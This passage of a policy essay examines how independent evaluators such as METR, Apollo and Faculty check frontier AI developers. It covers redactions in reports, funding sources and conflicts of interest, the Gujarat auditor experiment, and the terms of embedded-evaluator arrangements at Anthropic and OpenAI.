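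Even so, because METR was free to publish its conclusions, the public got information that it would not have got from Anthropic. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version added that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

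Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but many readers would probably have guessed a lower number from it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

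METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went further. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could have blocked these criticisms if it had kept a right of approval. They appeared in the month Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, although some investors may have welcomed the news that its research was speeding up.

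### Why developers want to review reports

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. *Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what a developer may want to protect, including a model's design, training methods and safeguards. It cites an estimate that better designs and methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a leak could save a competitor a lot of money. Details of safeguards could help people get around them, and training data can contain private or harmful material.

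They also mention less respectable reasons for secrecy. Secrecy about training data can protect a developer from copyright claims. A developer might also want to hide that it gave evaluators a different version of the model from the one it sells.

Bucknall and his colleagues describe the conflict with sets. Let $P_M$ be the information that the developer wants to keep from the evaluator, and $R_E$ the information that the evaluator needs from the developer. There is a privacy problem whenever the two overlap:

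$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset$$

Evaluators also keep some information secret. If a developer sees their test questions, the questions may end up in its training data, and later models could then do well by remembering the answers. Questions about hacking or weapons can also be dangerous in themselves.

Publication makes the conflict harder to resolve because competitors can read what is published, and a developer may be willing to show an evaluator things it would never show them. Deeper access can therefore lead to more redactions, as it did in November 2026, when METR had what it called "unprecedented access to internal data" at Anthropic.

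Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended those redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

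This is a better argument than commercial secrecy alone, because the public also has an interest in not speeding up a dangerous race. But the secrecy also benefits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't judge how useful the details would be to a competitor without seeing them. The argument could also justify hiding almost any evidence of rapid progress, which is what the public most needs to see if progress is dangerous.

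Evaluators mostly accept that developers should be able to protect real secrets. METR considers it very reasonable for a developer to check a report for sensitive technical details. Evaluators object when developers go further and control what the public learns about risk. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. CNA later carried a Reuters report that Anthropic had become more open in negotiations.

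Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in her own name, gives a more basic reason for publishing the evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" safety because the study of how people might lose control of AI is so new. She says companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She concludes that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment.

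Much of the disagreement is about how far readers can rely on an expert's conclusion without seeing the evidence. Investors accept a financial auditor's opinion without reading the company's invoices, partly because accounting has detailed rules for how to treat them. AI evaluation has no comparable rules. When METR says that evidence has several plausible interpretations and Anthropic then redacts it, readers learn something from METR's conclusion but can't tell how much it depended on METR's choice of interpretation.

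Developers and evaluators could reduce this problem without publishing every secret. A second evaluator could read the full evidence and reach its own conclusion. A developer could also agree to release redacted material after a fixed period, once competitors had less to gain from it. In an October 2026 proposal, METR asks developers to allow private interviews with staff, publication without long delays, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

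### Publishing without anyone's permission

Evaluators can avoid these negotiations by testing only models that are already public. METR evaluated models from DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 without the companies' involvement, so it had no private information for them to redact. But evaluators who work this way can't examine unreleased models, internal incidents or a developer's private evidence.

Even testing public models can get researchers into legal trouble. In a post published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Shayne Longpre and seven other researchers warned that the terms of service of many popular AI models, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, often prohibited the kind of testing that reveals dangerous flaws. A company could suspend a researcher's account or sue. The risk of suspension alone can deter researchers, because they may need the account for other research.

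The researchers asked companies for two voluntary commitments. One was a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow the rules for reporting flaws. The other was a technical safe harbour, a promise not to close or restrict their accounts for such testing. OpenAI extended its existing protections to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal.

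Safe harbours would also help evaluators who sign contracts. If a developer refused to let METR publish its conclusions, METR could turn down private access and test the public model instead. The developer would then have less to gain from insisting on control over the report.

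## Refusing developers' money, and the ties that remain

An evaluator that is free to publish may still soften its findings to win its next contract if the developer pays its staff. METR avoids this problem by refusing developers' money. Apollo Research charges developers but limits how they can pay, and the British state funds UK AISI. Researchers have also proposed funds that would pool money from many developers to hire evaluators.

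| Source of money | Who chooses the evaluator | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Donations (METR) | The developer, if METR agrees | Keeping access to models; donors' own interests |
| Developers' fees (Apollo) | The developer | Winning the next contract; keeping access |
| Taxes (UK AISI) | The state, if the developer gives access | Ministers' priorities; keeping access |
| Voluntary pooled fund (proposed) | The fund | Developers can stop contributing |
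| Compulsory pooled fund (proposed) | The fund | Lobbying over fees and rules |

### Donations, fees and taxes

METR lists among its supporters the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, some individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. It also earns a little from advising the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, including donations others make at their direction. Otherwise an employee could get round the rule by giving through a foundation.

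METR's rule was looser in 2025, when it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI developers, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Employees often hold shares in their company, so METR could have come to depend on people who would lose money if its findings hurt that company.

The main advantage of refusing developers' money is that readers can rule out payment as the reason for a favourable report, even if they don't know how METR wrote it. METR also says independent funding has been crucial to pursuing the research it finds most promising. A paying client might prefer tests that help it launch a product.

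Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It wants evaluation to grow into an industry like other well-established ones, and regards charging developers as the right arrangement until better mechanisms exist.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, make a good case that developers should pay for evaluations because they create the risks, profit from them and know the most about them. When donors pay instead, they subsidise some of the richest companies in the world. Income from fees also grows with the demand for evaluations, while donors can lose interest.

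Apollo has four rules to protect its judgment:

- It refuses work if the pay depends on the result.
- It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It keeps any employee with a financial interest in an organisation out of that organisation's evaluation.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

The ban on pay that depends on results stops a developer from buying a particular conclusion, but not from hiring a different evaluator next time. If an evaluator gets equal shares of its income from five developers, one unwelcome report could cost it 20% of that income, even if every contract pays a fixed fee. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that wants governments to license evaluators. He told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping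 stuff".

Apollo's ban on separate grants and investments doesn't mention the sale of products, such as its tool for monitoring coding agents. If a developer bought many copies, Apollo could lose those sales as well as the evaluation fee after a critical report. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid evaluators to sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. American law has restricted financial auditors in this way since 2002. A similar rule for products would close this gap, but Apollo would lose some income.

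UK AISI needs neither fees nor donations, so no developer or donor can threaten its budget. It can also spend public money on tests that nobody would pay for. But its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, wants people to use AI. The department's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes public trust in AI as vital to its adoption, and links adoption to jobs and business growth. State funding therefore isn't neutral, because the department has some reason to prefer reassuring results, though this doesn't show that ministers have influenced any of the institute's findings.

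Governments can also change their priorities. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to shield a body that supervises evaluators from political shifts, funding restrictions and public-sector salary caps. A state evaluator that has to compete with AI companies for staff faces the same problems.

### Whether donors can pay for the work

On 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. According to CNBC, its contributions for 2024 came to $13.6 million. Donors may pay their commitments over several years, so the two figures are not directly comparable, and doubling the $71 million is not a reliable way to estimate METR's annual income.

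The $71 million is still large compared with what evaluations cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs up to $600,000, and at that price the money would pay for 118 audits. If deeper audits cost $5 million a year for each company, it would cover five developers for nearly three years.

An estimate based on staffing gives a similar result. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If it had 50, at an assumed cost of $600,000 each per year including computing and overheads, $71 million would last a little over two years. This suggests that donors can pay for close scrutiny of a handful of companies, provided that they keep giving.

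Recruiting researchers may be harder than raising money. METR needs researchers who understand how developers train and monitor their models, and developers want to hire the same people. In its 2025 appeal for donations, METR said that fundraising limited its recruiting to some degree, especially because AI companies' pay was rising fast. METR's *Careers* page now advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies, but a nonprofit can't offer shares that might make an employee rich.

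Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Through the salaries they offer, developers affect the cost of independent evaluation even when they pay none of it. If they doubled those salaries and METR matched them, the same donations would pay for about half as many researchers.

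Donations also suit some evaluators better than others. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, called philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for a field that needs to grow. METR's fundraising success a year later weakens the complaint about size only for METR, which is unusually well known. A new evaluator with an equally good method can't expect donors to notice it.

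Some for-profit evaluators have raised money from investors. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models perform in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, according to CNBC. But investors expect a return, so the company must eventually earn enough from customers to provide one.

Donations will be a less suitable way to fund audits once laws require them. An Illinois law passed in 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Foundations may be glad to pay for research that developers would not fund, but they have much less reason to pay for a company's legal obligations. Once audits become routine, developers will probably have to pay for most of them, and it will matter whether they also choose the auditor.

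### What changed when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment in India on how auditors are paid. The state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as a developer does when it hires an evaluator.

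The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for a new system, while the others continued as before. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff went back to some plants, also chosen at random, and repeated the measurements.
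- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in a chimney's smoke. The independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors had reported many readings just below the limit, which suggests that they were inventing or adjusting results rather than measuring badly.

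Suppose there were 100 plants and all seven reported violators really exceeded the limit. Of the 93 plants that passed, 52 were also violators. A plant that passed its audit therefore had a 56% chance of exceeding the limit, compared with 59% for a plant picked at random. The audits gave almost no information, although every plant's owner could truthfully say that an outside expert had inspected it.

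Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. If the 52 false passes fell by the same proportion, about 10 would remain. Roughly 51 plants would then pass, and about 20% of them would be violators. This calculation is rough because the 80% figure covers several pollutants, but it shows how much more reliable a pass would be. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

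Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the crash of 2008, when banks paid them to rate the banks' securities. Kalkar and colleagues write that if one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank would go to another that agreed to. Investors trusted the ratings and lost money when the housing market collapsed.

The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars for consulting as well as for the audit. Koivula and Tlaie say that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. This case supports Apollo's ban on separate grants and investments, since Andersen's separate consulting work for Enron was part of the problem.

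Some of the lesson from Gujarat probably applies to AI. A professional who depends on a client can produce favourable reports year after year, and changing the incentives can quickly improve those reports. The science of pollution was not unusual, so the difference came from who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

But the researchers introduced several changes together, so the main comparison doesn't show how much central payment contributed on its own. METR's refusal of fees resembles only the change in payment. The developer can still choose METR, decide what to show it and invite someone else next year. An evaluator that takes no money but fears losing its next invitation may have some of the same incentives that the Gujarat auditors had before the changes.

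An AI evaluator's accuracy is also much harder to check. The staff in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second AI evaluator may share the first one's blind spots, and there is often no agreed limit to compare the result with. Paying evaluators more for accurate findings would be harder still, because a hidden flaw in a model may go undiscovered for years.

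Evaluators of frontier AI are also few and specialised. A fund could hardly assign a biology evaluator at random to investigate deception. It could choose at random between two or three qualified teams, but the developer could often guess which one it would get. The Gujarat auditors were commercial firms working in a system that the researchers found largely corrupt. There is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators invent results, so better incentives may make less difference.

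### Paying from a common pool

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a voluntary version of central payment in July 2025. Developers would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company spending $19 billion to $100 billion would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, so four such companies would provide $40 million to $200 million.

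An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for evaluators and rotate them, so that none worked with the same company for too long. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial funding and bring the members together.

Such a fund would loosen the tie between any one developer and its evaluator, but the developers would still control whether the fund survived. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, has a similar weakness. Kalkar and colleagues explain that Meta put $130 million into a trust, initially meant to cover six years. Meta can't take that money back, but the board depends on further contributions to keep operating.

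Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law that makes payment compulsory. One body would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees, assign the work and pay for it. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the administrator. A public body would approve the administrator's budget, and the administrator would publish an independent audit of its accounts every year.

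They would also keep a protected reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. This is the part of their plan most like the repeated measurements in Gujarat, and it may matter as much as pooling the fees. Other money would pay for shared testing methods, new evaluators and public reports, which would help organisations that donors have overlooked.

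Their examples from other industries support parts of the plan better than the whole. American companies listed on the stock exchange must pay fees that fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's supervision of auditors, but the companies still hire the auditors themselves. Drug companies pay fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, but the FDA is a government agency that can refuse approval. Gujarat is better evidence for a fund that assigns private auditors, although that was only a two-year experiment.

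The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is funded by both the US Environmental Protection Agency and motor manufacturers, but committees independent of those sponsors evaluate its projects. An AI fund could use a similar arrangement to keep companies and ministers out of the choice of evaluator.

Pooling would also give developers a shared interest in low fees and undemanding tests. No single developer could punish its evaluator, but developers could lobby together. The fund administrator would have considerable power, because an evaluator that displeased it could lose work at every company at once. Kalkar and colleagues have a stake in the idea, since several of them work for organisations involved in AI evaluation. That is a reason to examine the details of their plan, but it doesn't affect the evidence from India.

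Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that even Anthropic, which has agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture for evaluators, considers pooled or government money better in the long term. But no pooled fund can do much if evaluators lack access. If a law made developers pay but let them decide what evaluators could see, developers would still have a great deal of control.

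### Access and free model use

METR already depends on access from developers. Its *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided it with access and free tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process, and developers normally charge for them by the million. METR describes the free tokens as significant and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

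Free tokens are a payment in kind. If a developer withdrew them, METR would have to pay for the same work or do less of it. METR also receives smaller benefits. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. These benefits are useful for the job and aren't bribes, but they give METR more to lose.

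METR could now afford to buy at least some of its tokens for public models. That would make its refusal of developers' money more complete, but it would also give donors' money to the companies METR evaluates. As a compromise, METR could accept free tokens only for evaluations and publish their approximate value, so that readers could compare it with METR's budget.

METR can't buy access to an unreleased model elsewhere. That access also helps it raise money, since donors presumably give partly because METR can examine things that other researchers can't. A developer that denied METR access might therefore indirectly reduce its donations. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, made a similar point to CNBC, saying that it matters whether an unfavourable report will have consequences for an evaluator, as well as whether the evaluator gets paid.

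METR's need for good relations with developers affected how it wrote the Frontier Risk Report, even though the developers paid METR nothing. No rule about donors could have prevented this. A legal right of access would do more to prevent it, because developers could not withdraw access after a critical report.

### Former colleagues and friends

METR says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses any that remain in the assessment concerned. Apollo has a more definite rule about money, which excludes anyone with a financial interest from the evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a rule that also covers shares held by an evaluator's immediate family.

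METR disclosed in one of its reports that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) praised this candour but thought METR had understated the problem.

Gyges compared METR with financial auditors, whose independence rules cover personal relationships as well as money. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges argued that by that standard, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Gyges also pointed to METR's small staff and its lack of any authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and concluded that METR can't be a meaningful check on the company.

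The comparison is useful but harder to apply in a field this small. Many people who understand the most capable models have worked at the companies that build them, or live among people who work there. Barnes herself worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. An evaluator that excluded everyone who had worked at these companies would lose much of the knowledge it needs to notice a misleading answer. METR could more easily exclude staff from assessing the work of close friends, partners or recent employers, and say in each report how many people it had excluded.

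Readers may adjust too little for a conflict of interest they know about, as in the experiment with jars of coins. The phrase "strong social ties" is even harder to adjust for, because it could mean a few acquaintances or the partner of someone who wrote the report.

When METR was asking for donations in 2025, Barnes also said that it was definitely not immune from other conflicting incentives, and gave its openness to gifts from developers' employees and its free access to models as examples. METR has since stopped taking those gifts, but it still relies on free access.

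Past and future jobs can create a financial interest too. Koivula and Tlaie note that people who leave AI companies usually can't sell their shares immediately, so an evaluator may employ someone who still gains when a developer succeeds. An evaluator's staff may also hope to work for a developer later. Apollo's rule covers the shares, but that hope is much harder to detect. A waiting period before staff could join a company they had evaluated would help, though it would make recruiting even harder.

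Some of METR's ties come from its own earlier work. METR helped propose the safety policies in which developers promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable, and most major developers have since adopted such policies. METR now reviews some of the reports that developers write under them. Accountants worry that auditors who review their own work may be slow to see its faults. Some of METR's reputation depends on the policies, though developers did not pay it for the idea.

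Personal ties can also make an evaluator better informed, because people who trust METR may tell it things their employer would not. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them publicly said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, contact between a developer's staff and an evaluator doesn't always serve the developer.

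### The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic

David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to the Argentine news site El Destape. The site also reported that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that some of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism. That movement tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long paid for research on the dangers of AI.

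METR has answered the part of this charge that concerns payment by Anthropic. It says it takes no money from Anthropic or any other AI company, refuses donations from their employees, and will disclose conflicts that it can't remove. But its ban on donations doesn't cover investors in these companies, who can have more to gain from a favourable report than most employees do.

In September 2026, the writer Kevin Bass claimed that Anthropic shares owned by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund the Good Ventures Foundation and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, and that these organisations support METR. Protos reported the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* but said it had not checked it.

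Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle, and later estimated the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a 0.8% stake would be worth about $7.7 billion. Moskovitz said that the shares were entirely in the couple's foundation and brought them no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation.

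The link to METR is the weakest part of the allegation. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears on METR's list of supporters, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled charitable funds that can pass on money from unlisted donors. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that its confidentiality rules cover some information about funding and relationships with developers, so outsiders can't fully check the link.

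If a donor did hold a stake of that size, the possible conflict of interest would be large. A 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost the donor about $77 million, more than METR raised in six months. But the donor wouldn't necessarily want METR to be lenient. Someone who worries about AI might invest in the developer that seems most careful and also pay for independent criticism of it. METR's readers can't know which motive is stronger, so disclosure of such holdings would be useful.

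METR's published criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports are some evidence against the charge, since an evaluator that only wanted to help the company would be unlikely to have published them. They can't rule out a milder bias, such as interpreting unclear evidence in favor of a company it trusts.

Sacks also opposes the most obvious alternative, a government regulator. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported his view that such an agency would hobble the American technology industry and create long queues for new models. Anyone who rejects both a regulator and private evaluators with ties to Anthropic will find it difficult to say who should check the developers. Still, his opposition to a regulator doesn't make his concern about METR's ties wrong.

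METR could reduce that concern by extending its ban to donors with large holdings in AI developers. This might cost it a lot of funding, because people who have made money from AI are among those most likely to pay for research on its risks. METR would lose less funding if it instead required major donors to declare such holdings and published the declarations beside its list of supporters.

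## Evaluators working inside AI companies

In October 2026, six METR staff began working inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's, an arrangement known as embedding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed it a month earlier as the first step in slowing the improvement of AI models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then promised to give evaluators "employee-like access" too. Both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But as Reuters pointed out, the accord does not cover how evaluators should conduct their reviews, so each developer settles the terms by private contract.

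### What an insider can see

Outside testers can see what a model does but usually can't tell why. If it misbehaves, they can run more tests. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, an embedded evaluator could also follow the model's development, study the training that might have encouraged the behaviour, and ask staff about it. That would help the evaluator tell whether the failure was isolated or part of a wider problem.

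An insider can also study unreleased models, as METR did in its November 2026 study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had reported progress at 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR put the figure at 1.9 and explained that it was higher because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two figures are compatible, but nobody outside the company could have calculated METR's.

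Evaluators inside a company see poor evidence too. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave this very little weight, because respondents had put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. An outsider who heard only about the polls could easily have taken them more seriously.

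The length of METR's stay mattered as much as the data. Over the 11 weeks, METR changed its understanding of what might slow Anthropic down several times, and it still wasn't confident in its finding that there were no major bottlenecks. If METR had left after a week, it might have published a view that a longer stay would have changed.

A longer stay also allows more interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from a little-known website, reports about fifteen. If one in ten of the relevant staff knew something that contradicted the company's account and would say so, there would be a 79% chance that fifteen randomly chosen interviewees included at least one of them. With the single interview in METR's earlier review of Anthropic's answers, the chance would have been 10%. METR probably didn't choose its interviewees at random, so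 the true chance could be higher or lower.

### Three sets of terms

Embedding can mean very different things. The table compares a pilot at OpenAI with two arrangements at Anthropic. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Faculty at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Announced 18 September | Announced 15 October |
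| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | Still under discussion in October | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| Payment | METR takes no fees | Anthropic pays directly | METR takes no fees |
| Publication | A broad summary | Probably needs Anthropic's approval | Anthropic has no veto |
| Redaction | Evaluators could not independently disclose it | Approval would let Anthropic insist on cuts | Only in narrow categories; METR may object publicly |

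In the OpenAI pilot, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to review the company's internal systems. Both used OpenAI-issued computers that never left the premises. They gave OpenAI a full 61-page report, but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The summary appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended.

OpenAI had a good reason to keep the full report private, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help an attacker. But this doesn't explain why the evaluators could not say whether OpenAI had redacted anything. CNA reported that they had been free to disclose this in some earlier evaluations and expected more transparency in future ones. They could still say that they had assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was still expanding it, and that they had not verified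 the fixes OpenAI said it had since made.

A right to disclose redactions helps readers a lot. In the earlier example, developers edited three bad reports to look clean. After those edits, seven of the 47 clean-looking reports (14.9%) were about dangerous models. Suppose developers also removed genuine trade secrets that mattered to the conclusions from 11 of the other 44 reports, including one about a dangerous model.

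If evaluators could disclose important redactions, 14 reports would carry a warning, and four of the 14 models they covered (28.6%) would be dangerous. Of the 33 models whose reports had no warning, three (9.1%) would be dangerous. With honest evaluators, a clean report without a warning would be as useful as an unedited clean report. Under the terms of the OpenAI pilot, readers would have to treat all 47 reports alike.

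Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture has a different weakness, which is that Anthropic pays directly for the evaluation of its own models. Faculty's work includes attacking the models to find flaws, checking whether they behave as intended, and testing their safeguards. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years.

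That comes to at least $200 million a year from Anthropic, nearly three times the commitments that METR raised from all its donors in six months. This money could pay for far more testing than a nonprofit can afford. But Accenture, Faculty's parent company, also runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025. A harsh report from Faculty could therefore damage Accenture's other business with Anthropic, even if the evaluation fee were safe.

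METR has stronger terms at Anthropic. The company has no veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes this promise from Anthropic's announcement.

Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture remain off limits. According to the French technology site Clubic, Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies might leak architectural details, but says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The METR team also works separately from other METR researchers, and even those who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what it is doing.

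Isolating the six evaluators protects Anthropic's secrets but somewhat lowers the quality of their work, because they can't show a puzzling result to the colleagues best able to notice a mistake. In the Hugging Face investigation, a fresh reader might have noticed sooner that one of METR's AI agents had missed data.

### What counts as a narrow category

Anthropic had a much wider right to redact METR's 11-week study. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on what was missing. Those terms appear in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report.

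The new terms might not have protected the evidence that Anthropic removed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists details of computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. If these are among the narrow categories, Anthropic could still hide much of what drives its progress. METR would at least have an explicit right to say that it considered the cuts unjustified.

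Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, said the November study had begun well before the embedding programme and was separate from it, though readers could also mistake it for the programme's first result. In the same statement, which ETV Bharat printed, he nevertheless called the study a good illustration of why evaluators are useful. The study shows the value of deep access but gives little evidence of how Anthropic will apply the new limits on redaction.

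### Bargaining over editorial control

Anthropic changed its position on editorial control only shortly before it announced METR's terms. Amodei said in September that evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

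Anthropic replied that this description was not accurate for all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship.

Most of that reply is compatible with what Reuters reported. Anthropic denied seeking control over every evaluator but confirmed that it wanted approval rights over new ones. This is understandable, because Anthropic can't yet know whether a new evaluator will keep secrets. But a new evaluator also lacks the reputation that would make people notice if its findings were withheld. An approval right could end after the first report, or cover only facts and not conclusions, and still give Anthropic time to build trust.

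OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Soon afterwards, METR and Redwood published their summary of the summer pilot, whose terms did not allow them to disclose this. Those terms may have been older than the policy OpenAI described, but they show why evaluators should get written permission to disclose whether there were major redactions.

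Even without a right of approval, a developer can keep much control through confidentiality. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential, so a clause like this could cover most of the evidence for any conclusion. METR's terms at Anthropic handle this problem better because they limit the reasons for redaction.

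The companies worried mainly that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. They discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer might discourage staff from speaking frankly. If the ban applied to whole organisations rather than individuals, METR could no longer compare developers from the inside, as it did for its Frontier Risk Report.

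Separate teams would avoid that conflict, but six people at each of four developers would take up about half of METR's staff.

### The conditions evaluators asked for

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. By October, there were more than 200. They wanted every frontier developer to embed evaluators, under at least five conditions:

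- Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. No frontier developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on their findings.
- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence, after a time-limited process for necessary redactions.
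- Developers should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that would survive such findings.
- Evaluators should get the same relevant access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The next table sets the three arrangements against these conditions. Only METR's terms at Anthropic come close to meeting most of them.

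| Condition | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Faculty at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
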